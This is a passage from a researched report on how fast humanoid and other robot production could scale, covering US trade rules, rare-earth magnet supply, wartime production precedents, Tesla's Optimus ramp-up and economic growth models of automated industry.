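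A maker can also ask the Department of War for an exemption, but must submit a detailed plan for moving production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists exempted products that include a floor cleaner and several automated warehouse vehicles, but it describes none of them as a humanoid or a quadruped. A company that fails to follow its production plan may lose its exemption, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters* (2026).

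A robot assembled in America is exempt from the rule only if domestic components also make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026). Actuators make up at least 40 percent of a typical humanoid's parts cost, so if a company imports all of them, domestic parts can make up at most 60 percent and the robot counts as foreign, even if every other part is domestic.

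The two governments' rules therefore leave American robot makers with a trade-off. Importing a finished Chinese actuator may avoid the magnet licence, but it lowers the domestic share. Making the actuator in America raises that share but requires bare magnets, which are subject to the licence.

The United States may impose tariffs on imported robots and industrial machinery. In The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a proclamation of October 28, Trump declared these imports a threat to national security. He imposed no duties but ordered negotiations with trading partners, with a report due around April 26, 2027, after which the president may impose tariffs or quotas or subsidise domestic production. The proclamation also acknowledges that the country "lacks the capacity" to meet its own needs, as Legal 500's *White House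 Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes. Because it covers industrial machinery and parts, tariffs could raise the cost of the factories that the government wants companies to build.

### Effects on price and supply

The FCC's rule affects the cheapest robots most. Many laboratories use Unitree's humanoids because they are affordable, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). A buyer who has to switch from a basic Chinese quadruped to one from Boston Dynamics could pay more than ten times as much. For now, the rule exempts robots imported purely for research and development, according to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*.

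American companies disagree about the rule. Several founders told reporters that sourcing 65 percent of a robot's parts domestically is nearly impossible, because American motors, sensors and actuators are too expensive, too slow to arrive or unavailable. Employees have reportedly carried parts from China in their luggage to avoid delays to prototypes. Agility, the maker of Digit, welcomes the protection from cheaper competitors. TrendForce expects the restrictions to curb Chinese competition temporarily and reshape supply chains in the long term.

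World production should be affected much less. Chinese companies made nearly 90 percent of the humanoids sold in 2025, by Omdia's count, but only 22 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to customers outside China. Even a complete American ban would remove only part of that 22 percent.

### What it costs to build without Chinese parts

SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that a robot arm modelled on the UR5e, a common six-jointed machine, costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. The estimate is undated, but it was made when SemiAnalysis considered Unitree's G1 the only viable humanoid on the market, so the gap may have changed. The figure probably understates the cost of avoiding China completely, because many parts labelled as American contain Chinese components and materials.

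The gap is narrower for some individual parts. At Calypso Research's prices, a Japanese strain wave gear costs about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as one from China's Green Harmonic. The 14 in an Optimus would cost roughly $5,000 to $5,800 instead of $3,500.

How much the extra cost matters depends on the controller. Apply the 2.2 ratio to the $30,000 robot in Binder's payback calculation, and its price rises to $66,000. (The ratio comes from an arm, so it is only a rough guide to a humanoid.)

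| Pace of the robot | Payback at $30,000 | Payback at $66,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as a bare-handed worker | 6 weeks | 13 weeks |
| As fast as the PhAIL operators | 24 weeks | About a year |
| As fast as the best controller in that test | 2.4 years | More than 5 years |

A company with excellent software could afford the added cost of avoiding Chinese suppliers, but with the controllers in that test, the same cost could mean that a robot reaches the end of its working life before it pays for itself.

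### Ways round a magnet shortage

The quickest protection is to stockpile magnets. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) describes the suspension as a chance for companies to do so. Tesla reportedly aims to make more than 1,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2026. If each robot uses 1.4 to 2.8 kilograms of magnets, three months of production at 1,000 a week would take 18 to 36 tonnes, which would fit in a small warehouse. At the long-term target of 20,000 a week, it would take up to 730 tonnes. But manufacturers shape magnets for a particular motor, so a stockpile loses value when engineers change the design, as Tesla is still doing with Optimus.

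Actuator makers outside China solve only part of the problem. Schaeffler has agreed to supply the London company Humanoid with more than half its joint actuators until 2031, a seven-digit number of units. *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026) reports that Taiwanese companies are moving from single parts to complete actuator modules for the American market. Japan's Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco already make precision gearboxes. These suppliers can replace Chinese gears and assembly, but The Next Web points out that an actuator assembled in Germany still contains a magnet refined in China.

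Making replacement magnets outside China requires a new industry, from separating the ores to pressing and finishing the alloy. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this overly optimistic and reports that China is expected to stay dominant until at least 2030. The European Union wants no single outside country to supply more than 65 percent of its consumption of each strategic raw material by 2030, but it has almost no refining capacity to meet this target. If China's October 2025 rules came back into force, new plants would also struggle to get Chinese separation equipment.

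A company with a few months' stock of magnets could keep producing through another delay like the one in 2025. If China refused to license magnet exports for several years, any practical stockpile would run out. Chinese factories would still have magnets, but robot production elsewhere would be limited until other countries had built refineries and magnet plants.

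## Production ramp-ups, past and present

A robot maker with a secure supply of parts still has to build a factory and get a new production line to work. To estimate how quickly an industry could do this, Denain and Rivière looked at wars that made governments want far more of a product than factories were making. They compared annual output growth before and after the jump in demand.

### Growth under wartime demand

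A yearly multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. If output grows by the same factor *m* every year, its doubling time in months is

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln m}$$

Before the United States entered the Second World War, its factories multiplied their output of fighter planes by 1.25 each year, a rate that doubles output every 37 months. During the war, they multiplied it by 2.8 each year, which doubles output every eight months.

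| Case | Yearly multiplier, before → after | Doubling time in months, before → after | Ratio of the multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 → 2.8 | 37 → 8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 → 4.47 | 9 → 6 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 → 1.91 | 30 → 13 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 → 4.65 | No growth → 5 | 4.7 |
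| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 → 1.7 | No growth → 16 | 1.7 |
| Drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 → 1.32 | 80 → 30 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière take ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable and apply them to robots. Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a doubling time of about five to seven months, close to their published range of five to eight. For industrial arms, drones and wheeled robots, they get doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

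This method works poorly for humanoids. On the 2022–2025 trend, their output quadruples every year, nearly matching the growth of American tank production in wartime. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 would give growth far beyond anything in the table. Denain and Rivière therefore assume that humanoid growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, and apply the ratios only from then on.

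The ratio can also be the same for very different accelerations. Shell makers and American tank makers both have a ratio of 1.7, but the shell makers went from no growth to growing 70 percent a year, while the tank makers went from more than doubling each year to more than quadrupling. Only the tank makers were already growing quickly when the shock came, as humanoid and quadruped makers are now, so just one case shows that a fast-growing industry can speed up this much.

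### How much the wartime cases resemble robots

The closest precedent for a robot ramp-up is the production of tanks and fighter planes, which are also complicated machines with many moving parts. Car companies converted their factories to build military vehicles. But governments guaranteed the purchases and could redirect whole industries, and output collapsed as soon as the orders stopped. A robot maker has to persuade customers to buy, and its suppliers know that those customers may leave.

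Synthetic rubber is a bulk chemical, so its multiplier has little to do with assembling machines. Its history is more useful as a warning about starting from almost nothing, because the United States needed four years to build the industry even with wartime urgency and enormous government spending. Artillery shells are far simpler than robots, yet their output grew more slowly than that of American tanks or planes. The countries making the shells were supplying a war rather than fighting it, so their experience may be a better guide to how a peacetime economy responds.

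Denain and Rivière's figure of 1.32-fold annual growth for drones is hard to reconcile with the rest of what they report. Production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video headset, began in small workshops and rose to more than two million a year. At 1.32-fold annual growth, going from 100,000 to two million would take almost 11 years. The figure probably covers drones of all kinds, most of which had nothing to do with the war. The growth from small workshops will also not carry over to humanoids, because it relied on people being able to assemble a small drone without a purpose-built production line.

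Denain and Rivière do not know whether these precedents are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. A machine that could do most manual work would be worth more than any of these products, so investors might spend more to remove each obstacle. But the table contains only ramp-ups that succeeded.

### Factories and the people to run them

Output can't rise far above its present trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is the fastest China could manage with unlimited money. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

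Converting a car plant instead of putting up a new building is the main way for Western companies to save time. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from combustion to electric vehicles, and Denain and Rivière estimate that conversions in the United States generally take 6 to 10 months. In China, conversion saves little time because a new building goes up almost as fast.

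Their estimate of how many factories the world would need starts from RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory, which has 70,000 square feet of floor. Agility wants it to make 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will manage 60 percent of that:

6,000 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year

Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so about 0.09 humanoids per square foot is believable for a mature plant. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

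RoboFab is still far below that density. It makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and even at the density implied by 500 a year, making ten million humanoids would take about 250 of those giant factories instead of 20. The estimate therefore assumes that humanoid makers will learn to run their factories about as well as carmakers do.

The number of workers is less of an obstacle. Building 20 factories with 2,000 construction workers at each site would take 40,000 people. Battery plants need about as many people to run as to build, and car plants need two to three times as many, so running all 20 factories would take 40,000 to 120,000. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction. The workforce would be far larger at the ratio in RoboFab's plan, which has 500 staff making 10,000 robots a year. Making ten million a year would then take 500,000 people,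 though larger factories should need fewer people per robot. These figures exclude workers at parts suppliers.

### Tesla converts a car line

Tesla is converting part of its factory in Fremont, California, to build Optimus. It ended production of the Model S and Model X there in early May 2026 and moved workers and engineers from those cars to the robot programme, as Lambert reports. Workers cleared the old line in 46 days, according to Teslarati.

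Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Optimus sites in California and Texas as under construction and gives no capacity figure for either. The *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists the same status, though by then Tesla was installing its first Optimus production lines in Fremont. The company planned to send the first robots to an internal training centre, the Optimus Academy, to practise tasks and record data.

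On October 21 Tesla announced that it had started production on its high-volume lines. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reproduces a post in which Tesla called the new robots the first of production quality. The conversion had taken about five and a half months from the end of car production, slightly less than Denain and Rivière's range, although some equipment was still missing.

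Tesla has disclosed very little about output. Its third-quarter update describes Fremont as in an "Early Ramp" and sets no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) goes through the company's filings one by one and finds no count of robots built. Unnamed sources told The Information that weekly output had risen from a few dozen robots in the second quarter to several hundred in August. If they are right, Tesla was building robots in quantity, presumably as test units, before it announced the start of production.

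### Why Optimus is hard to manufacture

On the second-quarter earnings call, held the day Tesla (2026) published its update, Musk said Optimus was the hardest product to scale that the company had ever made, because every part is new. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors, windscreens and body panels from existing suppliers. For Optimus, it has had to find and develop suppliers or make the parts itself. Musk therefore expects output to follow an S-curve, with a long period of slow growth before a steep climb.

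When an analyst asked in October which parts of the design were still changing, a Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest, along with custom gears that were not yet reliable enough (Lambert). Musk said the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant rubbing, and that a robot's skin cannot heal. Softer materials usually wear faster.

Some suppliers also could not maintain the quality of their parts as volumes rose, according to The Information's sources. Musk expects a shortage of AI chips unless Tesla builds its own chip plant, a constraint that counts of gears and motors leave out.

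Durability may matter as much as the production rate. Among the problems still to solve, Musk listed making sure that a robot does not wear out after a month of use. If a factory produces at a steady rate, the number of working robots eventually settles at

*working robots = robots built per week × weeks each one lasts*

A factory making 20,000 robots a week could sustain a fleet of about 87,000 if each robot lasted one month, with all its output going to replace worn-out machines. If each lasted three years, the fleet could reach about 3.1 million. Replaceable parts ease this limit, since a worn finger doesn't have to mean scrapping the robot, but someone still has to make and fit the new fingers.

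The software is not ready either. Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026) describes robots that handle trained tasks well but struggle with small variations, and that can need several days of training for a fairly simple new task. To address this, Tesla plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 robots to work in the Academy. At 1,000 a week, filling it would take 10 to 20 weeks of output, so during that time Tesla could use every robot it builds even if no customer wanted one.

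### The target of 20,000 a week

Tesla has sized the Fremont line for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. ETV Bharat reports that Musk wants to reach this rate by the end of 2027. On the October call, he gave a looser estimate of at least a year and perhaps somewhat longer, because parts of the design were still changing, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026). At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, he said he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 (MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026)).

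If Tesla reaches 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026, as its managers reportedly intend, it would have to double output every 2.8 months to reach 20,000 a week one year later. At the pace of American wartime tank production, the same increase would take two years. One factory can grow faster than a national industry because most of its machines are already in place and only need to be made to work. But Tesla would have to bring the line up to capacity while still redesigning the robot's hand, and each change to the hand can require changes to the tools that make it.

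Tesla's record gives reason for doubt. In January 2025 Musk promised 10,000 robots that year, and in January 2026 he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek. Kundu (2025), in *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges*, reports that Tesla's working goal was at least 5,000 robots, but engineers objected that this was unrealistic and the company cut it to 2,000. Tesla then halted production because of problems with the hands, leaving a stock of bodies without hands or forearms. If these were the robots whose missing arms Musk has blamed on the magnet shortage, the hand design would have delayed them even with enough magnets.

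| Tesla's target | Date of the target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robots in 2025 | January 2025 | No robots doing useful work by January 2026 |
| At least 5,000 in 2025, then 2,000 | During 2025 | Production halted; bodies stored without hands |
| Million-a-year line starting toward the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Production under way by October 2026, at an undisclosed rate |
| More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Reported in September 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
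| 20,000 a week | October 2026 | Due in late 2027 or later |

Tesla did meet the third target, a date for starting a production line, which it set on its third-quarter 2025 earnings call (Tesla, 2025). But it has missed its targets for numbers of robots by wide margins. Electrek points out that the Cybertruck took more than a year to go from first production to meaningful volume, even though Tesla already knew how to build cars.

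### Unitree and AgiBot

The two largest Chinese makers have done better. AgiBot planned to build up to 5,000 robots in 2025, the same target as Tesla, and the research firm Omdia counted about 5,200 shipments. Omdia counted 4,200 for Unitree, which itself reported more than 5,500. Wang expected to ship between 10,000 and 20,000 humanoids in 2026. Shipping 20,000 would be two fifths of the 50,000 that Counterpoint projects for the whole industry.

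These companies had an easier task, because laboratories, shows and training centres will buy a robot without hands that match a person's. Factories can multiply their output of simple humanoids within a year, as the two makers did, but Tesla's difficulties show how much harder this is when the robot has 50 hand actuators and has to work every day.

### How costs fall as output grows

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If each doubling of output cuts the cost by a fraction *b*, then after *n* doublings a product that first cost *C*₀ costs

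$$C_n = C_0\,(1-b)^n$$

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 when the industry makes 10,000 a year. It assumes that the cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of output, the historical rate for solar power. A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings, so the cost falls to $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $10,700.

The result depends very heavily on the assumed rate. Todd notes that estimates for other industries run from 5 to 40 percent.

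| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 40% | $600 |

The lowest figure is probably less than the materials would cost, so costs could not keep falling at that rate for ten doublings. At the highest figure, a humanoid would still cost more than many cars.

Another reason to doubt that the whole robot would follow the solar curve is that parts makers learn from their own total output, and robots add little to it at first. Doubling humanoid production from 16,000 to 32,000 a year raises world production of strain wave gears by less than 2 percent. The early savings should come mostly from assembly and from parts that only robots use, such as hands and compact roller screws. Those parts are among the most expensive, so the savings could still be large.

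Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall well below $10,000, because a humanoid contains only about a tenth of the material in a car. That alone would suggest $1,000, which he doubles to $2,000 because precise joints are hard to make. A $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour in hardware, and roughly twice that with maintenance. Electricity would add about three cents an hour. If the same robot lasted only a month, its hardware would cost almost $14 an hour, so whether cheap robots provide cheap labour also depends on solving the durability problem that Tesla is working on.

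According to Teslarati, Tesla executives say the cost of making Optimus is heading toward the expected cost of the Cybercab, the company's driverless taxi. They have not published figures for either cost.

### Could car plants build a billion robots a year?

Todd also asks how many robots the world's existing factories could make if they stopped making something else. Car plants turn out about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, and if conversion wastes half the capacity, the answer is

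135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years. He offers it as an order-of-magnitude estimate, asks readers who know manufacturing to correct it, and warns that another input, such as a particular sensor, could run short first.

One reader replied that weight is the wrong measure. Most of a car's mass is pressed and welded metal with loose tolerances, while a robot is full of small parts that must fit together to within micrometres. He argued that getting these parts through several layers of suppliers would limit production, and that every finished robot would need time for calibration. He expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That estimate looks too pessimistic, partly because he imagined robots with 240 joints, about three times as many as Optimus has actuators.

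The core of the objection is still sound. A billion of the simple humanoids in Denain and Rivière's parts count would need 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times as many as the world makes now. Car plants have few of the machines needed to make them. Musk's remark that Optimus had no supply chain also supports the objection, since Tesla is a carmaker and had every reason to reuse what it had.

Even for final assembly, a conversion by weight may overstate how many robots car plants could make. Denain and Rivière expect a mature factory to make about as many humanoids per square foot as a car plant makes cars. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield roughly 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Tesla, by contrast, wants to make a million robots a year in the space where it made the Model S and Model X. In the year to June 2026, it built fewer than 46,000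 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, some of them in Texas. Its target therefore implies more than 20 robots for every car, against about nine in Todd's calculation. However, the old line may have been running well below its capacity, and it won't be clear how many robots the space can produce until Tesla has built them.

Todd expects expansion to take much longer if companies cannot use car plants. Output would take almost 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion if it doubled every year, and 44 years at the 30 percent annual growth that many large companies have sustained.

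### What output could reach by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine their historical growth rates with the time needed for factories and parts. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They also assume that customers want as many as they can get and that funding doesn't limit production. Applying the wartime ratios for three years gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

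Their final estimates are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for suppliers, especially reducer makers, to expand. The table also shows the growth each estimate would require, first over all three years and then if output did not grow in 2028.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Doubling time over three years | Doubling time over two years |
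|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 9–12 months | 6–8 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer supply expands aggressively and factories open on time | 6–8 months | 4–5 months |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Under 6 months | Under 4 months |

Robot production could reach the lowest estimate by growing no faster than American fighter plane or tank production did in the Second World War, even if expansion started a year late. To reach the middle estimate, it would have to grow as fast as in those precedents if expansion started immediately, and faster than in any of them if it started a year late. To exceed 15 million, makers would probably also have to choose simple designs without dexterous hands.

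Tesla's production targets alone, if met, would cover much of this. Two or three lines like the one in Fremont, running at full rate, would produce enough robots to match the lowest estimate. The company's long-term target for its Texas site alone is 10 million robots a year, the top of the middle range. Denain and Rivière's estimate of the space needed implies that this output would fill about 20 factories as large as the one Tesla already has there.

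Production of machines with fewer difficult parts could be scaled up sooner. Denain and Rivière consider 2 to 5 million quadrupeds a year clearly achievable, and their central estimate is 8 to 15 million. They think drone makers could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting hard limits, and 300 to 500 million with great effort, because drones need fewer special factories and no precision gearboxes.

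All these figures are yearly rates at the end of 2030, so the number of robots in use would be smaller at first. They also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers carry out the expansion, with no help from the robots already built.

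## Growth models: when robots build robots

If robots could do all the work of making robots and the mines, factories and power stations that supply them, the number of human workers would no longer limit production. Growth would depend on how fast the robots could reproduce themselves and everything they need. No economy has worked this way, so researchers estimate the speed with models. In some models, a fully automated economy could double in about a year, while in one by two leading growth economists, automation adds only 4 percent to output by 2040. Much of the disagreement is about whether machines will take over every task in industry or only most of them.

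### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy that reinvests all its output and keeps its current production methods. For example, in a hypothetical economy, each workshop consists of one machine tool and one robot to run it. A workshop can make either one machine tool or nine robots in a year.

A new workshop needs one of each, so the best plan is for 90 percent of the workshops to make machine tools and 10 percent to make robots. A hundred workshops then produce 90 machine tools and 90 robots a year, enough for 90 new workshops. The growth rate *g* is 0.9 a year. If new workshops start producing immediately, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is

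$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g} = \frac{0.693}{0.9} \approx 0.77 \text{ years}$$

or about nine months. If a tenth of the machine tools and robots wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.8.

If robots were ten times harder to make, so that a workshop produced only 0.9 a year, just over half the workshops would have to make robots and the growth rate would fall to 0.47. The doubling time would rise to about 18 months, only twice as long, because machine tools took most of the effort when robots were easier to make.

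A real economy has hundreds of goods, but the principle is the same. If *x* lists the output of every industry, then

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *A* gives the materials and parts each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment and buildings it must have for each unit of yearly output. The remaining output goes into new capacity. For a given set of production methods, only one value of *g*, the von Neumann growth rate, lets all the industries grow at the same rate with nothing left over.

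### Binder's calculation for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a four-part series, Binder applies this method to the American economy. Government input-output tables for 2017 record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and companion data cover each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. Binder notes that the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed such tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. However, Leontief was not projecting an economy in which the entire workforce had been replaced.

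Binder's model replaces all workers with computing and adds robot bodies to do the physical work. It assumes that each robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock at a human pace, doing the work of about four full-time employees. The model leaves out foreign trade, consumption and any new technology beyond the automation itself. The results depend on how many hours a week the factories run.

| How factories run | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
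|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.56 | 15 months | 25 months |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 12 months | 20 months |
| Around the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 18 months |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.26 | 7 months | 12 months |

The cost of robots has a limited effect because robots make up a small part of economic output. In the economy's fastest-growing form, robots account for 1.4 percent of output and data centres for 0.5 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for construction and 17.1 percent for machinery.

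The last column also gives a rough idea of how slow the robots could be. A robot working at a quarter of human pace costs four times as much per hour of human work replaced, which is within the tenfold range that Binder tested. That range covers the pace of the human operators in the PhAIL bin-picking test, but not the best learned controller, which took about 21 times as long as a bare hand. Slow robots could also leave expensive machines idle, which a higher robot price does not capture.

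### What depletion, delays and consumption take away

The model's growth rate falls as Binder adds more of the costs of a real economy. The figures below assume factories run around the clock, with realistic downtime.

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
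| Time to build and install new capital | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference, and it is a choice about how much to reinvest, not a physical limit. Binder illustrates it with a standard formula for weighing present against future consumption, which in this case results in the economy growing at slightly over half its maximum rate.

Oil would be the first natural resource to run short. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied all the energy, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, before counting delays or consumption. The lower figure is still optimistic, because four hours of storage would not last the night. Metals are less of a constraint, since iron ore is plentiful and aluminium can replace copper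 in many uses.

Delays take a larger bite out of growth when the economy is growing quickly. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a one-sector model. If the economy would grow at rate *a* without delays, and new capital takes *τ* years to start producing, the actual growth rate satisfies

$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With *a* = 0.79, *g* is about 0.59 if the delay is six months and about 0.37 if it is two years. With the two-year delay, doubling *a* to 1.58 would raise *g* only to 0.54, an increase of less than 50%. Technology that makes factories more productive therefore helps much less if they still take years to build.

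The effective delay between using materials and starting production is about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took 168 days to build, so its effective delay was about three months.

### Faster production methods

Binder's first calculation is based on the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that an economy adapted to cheap robot labour could double every four to eight months, still without new technology. It would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and it could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner.

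An economy with cheap robots could also go back to older methods. By Binder's calculation, the American economy's von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machines and so needed more capital for each unit of output. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and fewer machines than a modern mill with five. If robots were cheap, the old mill would be the better investment, but it would need ten times as many robots as the modern one. The faster growth estimates therefore depend more on robots being cheap and plentiful.

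Energy capacity could also grow much faster with new designs. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes solar panels that last one year instead of 25 and use very little material. Power systems built from them could double in ten days to a month, but this would require solar cells that no company yet makes at scale. Binder adds that robots and chips need longer supply chains and might then limit growth instead.

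### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy produces many consumer goods and services but few machine tools and almost no robots. A simple model estimates how long the shift to the right mix would take.

Let *K* be the value of the automated sector, meaning robots, automated factories and the power plants that supply them. This sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. Investors also put a share *s* of the existing economy's yearly output *Y* into it. The sector's capital therefore grows by *gK* + *sY* a year, and if it starts from nothing,

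$$K(t) = \frac{sY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

If producing one unit of yearly output takes *v* units of capital, total output has doubled when *K* reaches *vY*. This happens at

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gv}{s}\right)$$

Take Binder's growth rate of 0.59, which includes mining costs and building delays, and a capital-output ratio of 3, roughly that of the United States. If investors put in 13 percent of output, about the share that now goes into buildings and equipment, the time is

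$$t = \frac{1}{0.59}\ln\left(1 + \frac{0.59 \times 3}{0.13}\right) = \frac{2.68}{0.59} \approx 4.5 \text{ years}$$

The table gives the time for other growth rates and investment shares. The rate of 0.46 applies when robots and computing cost ten times as much.

| Share of output invested | *g* = 0.79 | *g* = 0.59 | *g* = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3.7 years | 4.5 years | 5.3 years |
| 1% | 6.9 years | 8.8 years | 10.7 years |
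| 0.1% | 9.8 years | 12.7 years | 15.7 years |

Even a small investment eventually doubles the economy, because the automated sector produces most of its own growth. In the middle column, reducing the investment from 13 percent to 1 percent of output delays the doubling by only about four years.

This model treats all capital as one kind, so it cannot show which industry would delay the others. Binder therefore modelled the transition with 71 industries, looking for the fastest path that keeps present consumption from falling. With factories running around the clock, energy output takes about 2.4 years to double if new capital works immediately, and about four years with realistic construction delays. The second doubling takes only about two years, because by then the economy has more of the industries it needs. If factories keep their present hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even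 without delays.

In this model, machinery and metals double within months because they are small industries today and most of their output can go into growth. Energy is the slowest part of the transition because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Binder finds this broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's estimates, which the series summarises as 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030 if demand surges.

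But the model treats a robot as a blend of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, made in something like a car factory. It has no separate industry for strain wave gears or roller screws, so it cannot represent a shortage of them. The model shows that robots would use a small share of the economy's resources, but not whether a few specialised suppliers could expand fast enough. The experience with Optimus suggests that they might struggle at first.

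### AI working through human hands

The transition model starts from full automation, but AI could raise physical output before then by directing people. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, treats this as the first of three stages, followed by robot factories that run without people and then by nanotechnology.

In the first stage, workers carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI system watches them, advises each one, improves the factory's processes and coordinates large projects. This requires no new robots. If it raised the output of a million workers by 10 percent, it would add as much work as 100,000 extra people. At the rates measured in the PhAIL test, matching that would take about 830,000 robots with the best controller tested, or 160,000 with software as good as the human operators. Factories built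 only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

Davidson and Hadshar expect a much larger gain, of about tenfold, which a summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says could come within a few years. They multiply three rough estimates:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Bringing workers closer to the level of the best | 2 times |
| Running organisations as well as the best firms | 3 times |
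| Moving people from desk jobs to manual work | 2 times |
| Combined | 12 times, rounded to 10 |

The estimate is probably too high. The first two gains overlap, because well-run firms also tend to have better workers. The third requires the number of manual workers to double, which is impossible in countries where most people already do manual work. The most productive tenth of American factories get at least 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average factory, but Binder is more cautious about management and attributes only about a third of the differences between factories to things that AI could improve.

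Machines limit the gain too. In Binder's calculation with free labour, running American factories around the clock raises the growth rate by about 40 percent, and running them without any downtime raises it 2.3-fold. Existing equipment therefore seems to have far too little spare capacity for a tenfold increase in output, however well AI directed the workers, and most of the increase would have to wait for new equipment.

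The gain from directing people can also happen only once, because a person can work only so efficiently and a factory cannot manufacture more people. Davidson and Hadshar add that the speed of this stage would depend on regulation and on how readily workers adapt to taking instructions from a machine.

### How fast robot factories could double

In the second stage, robots replace human labour, so their number can grow without more workers. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate by two methods that the stock would double in about a year, given today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

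The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment, so the sector would take about two years to reproduce them. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make production two to four times faster. Allowing for construction time, they estimate that reproducing the buildings and equipment would take a year or less.

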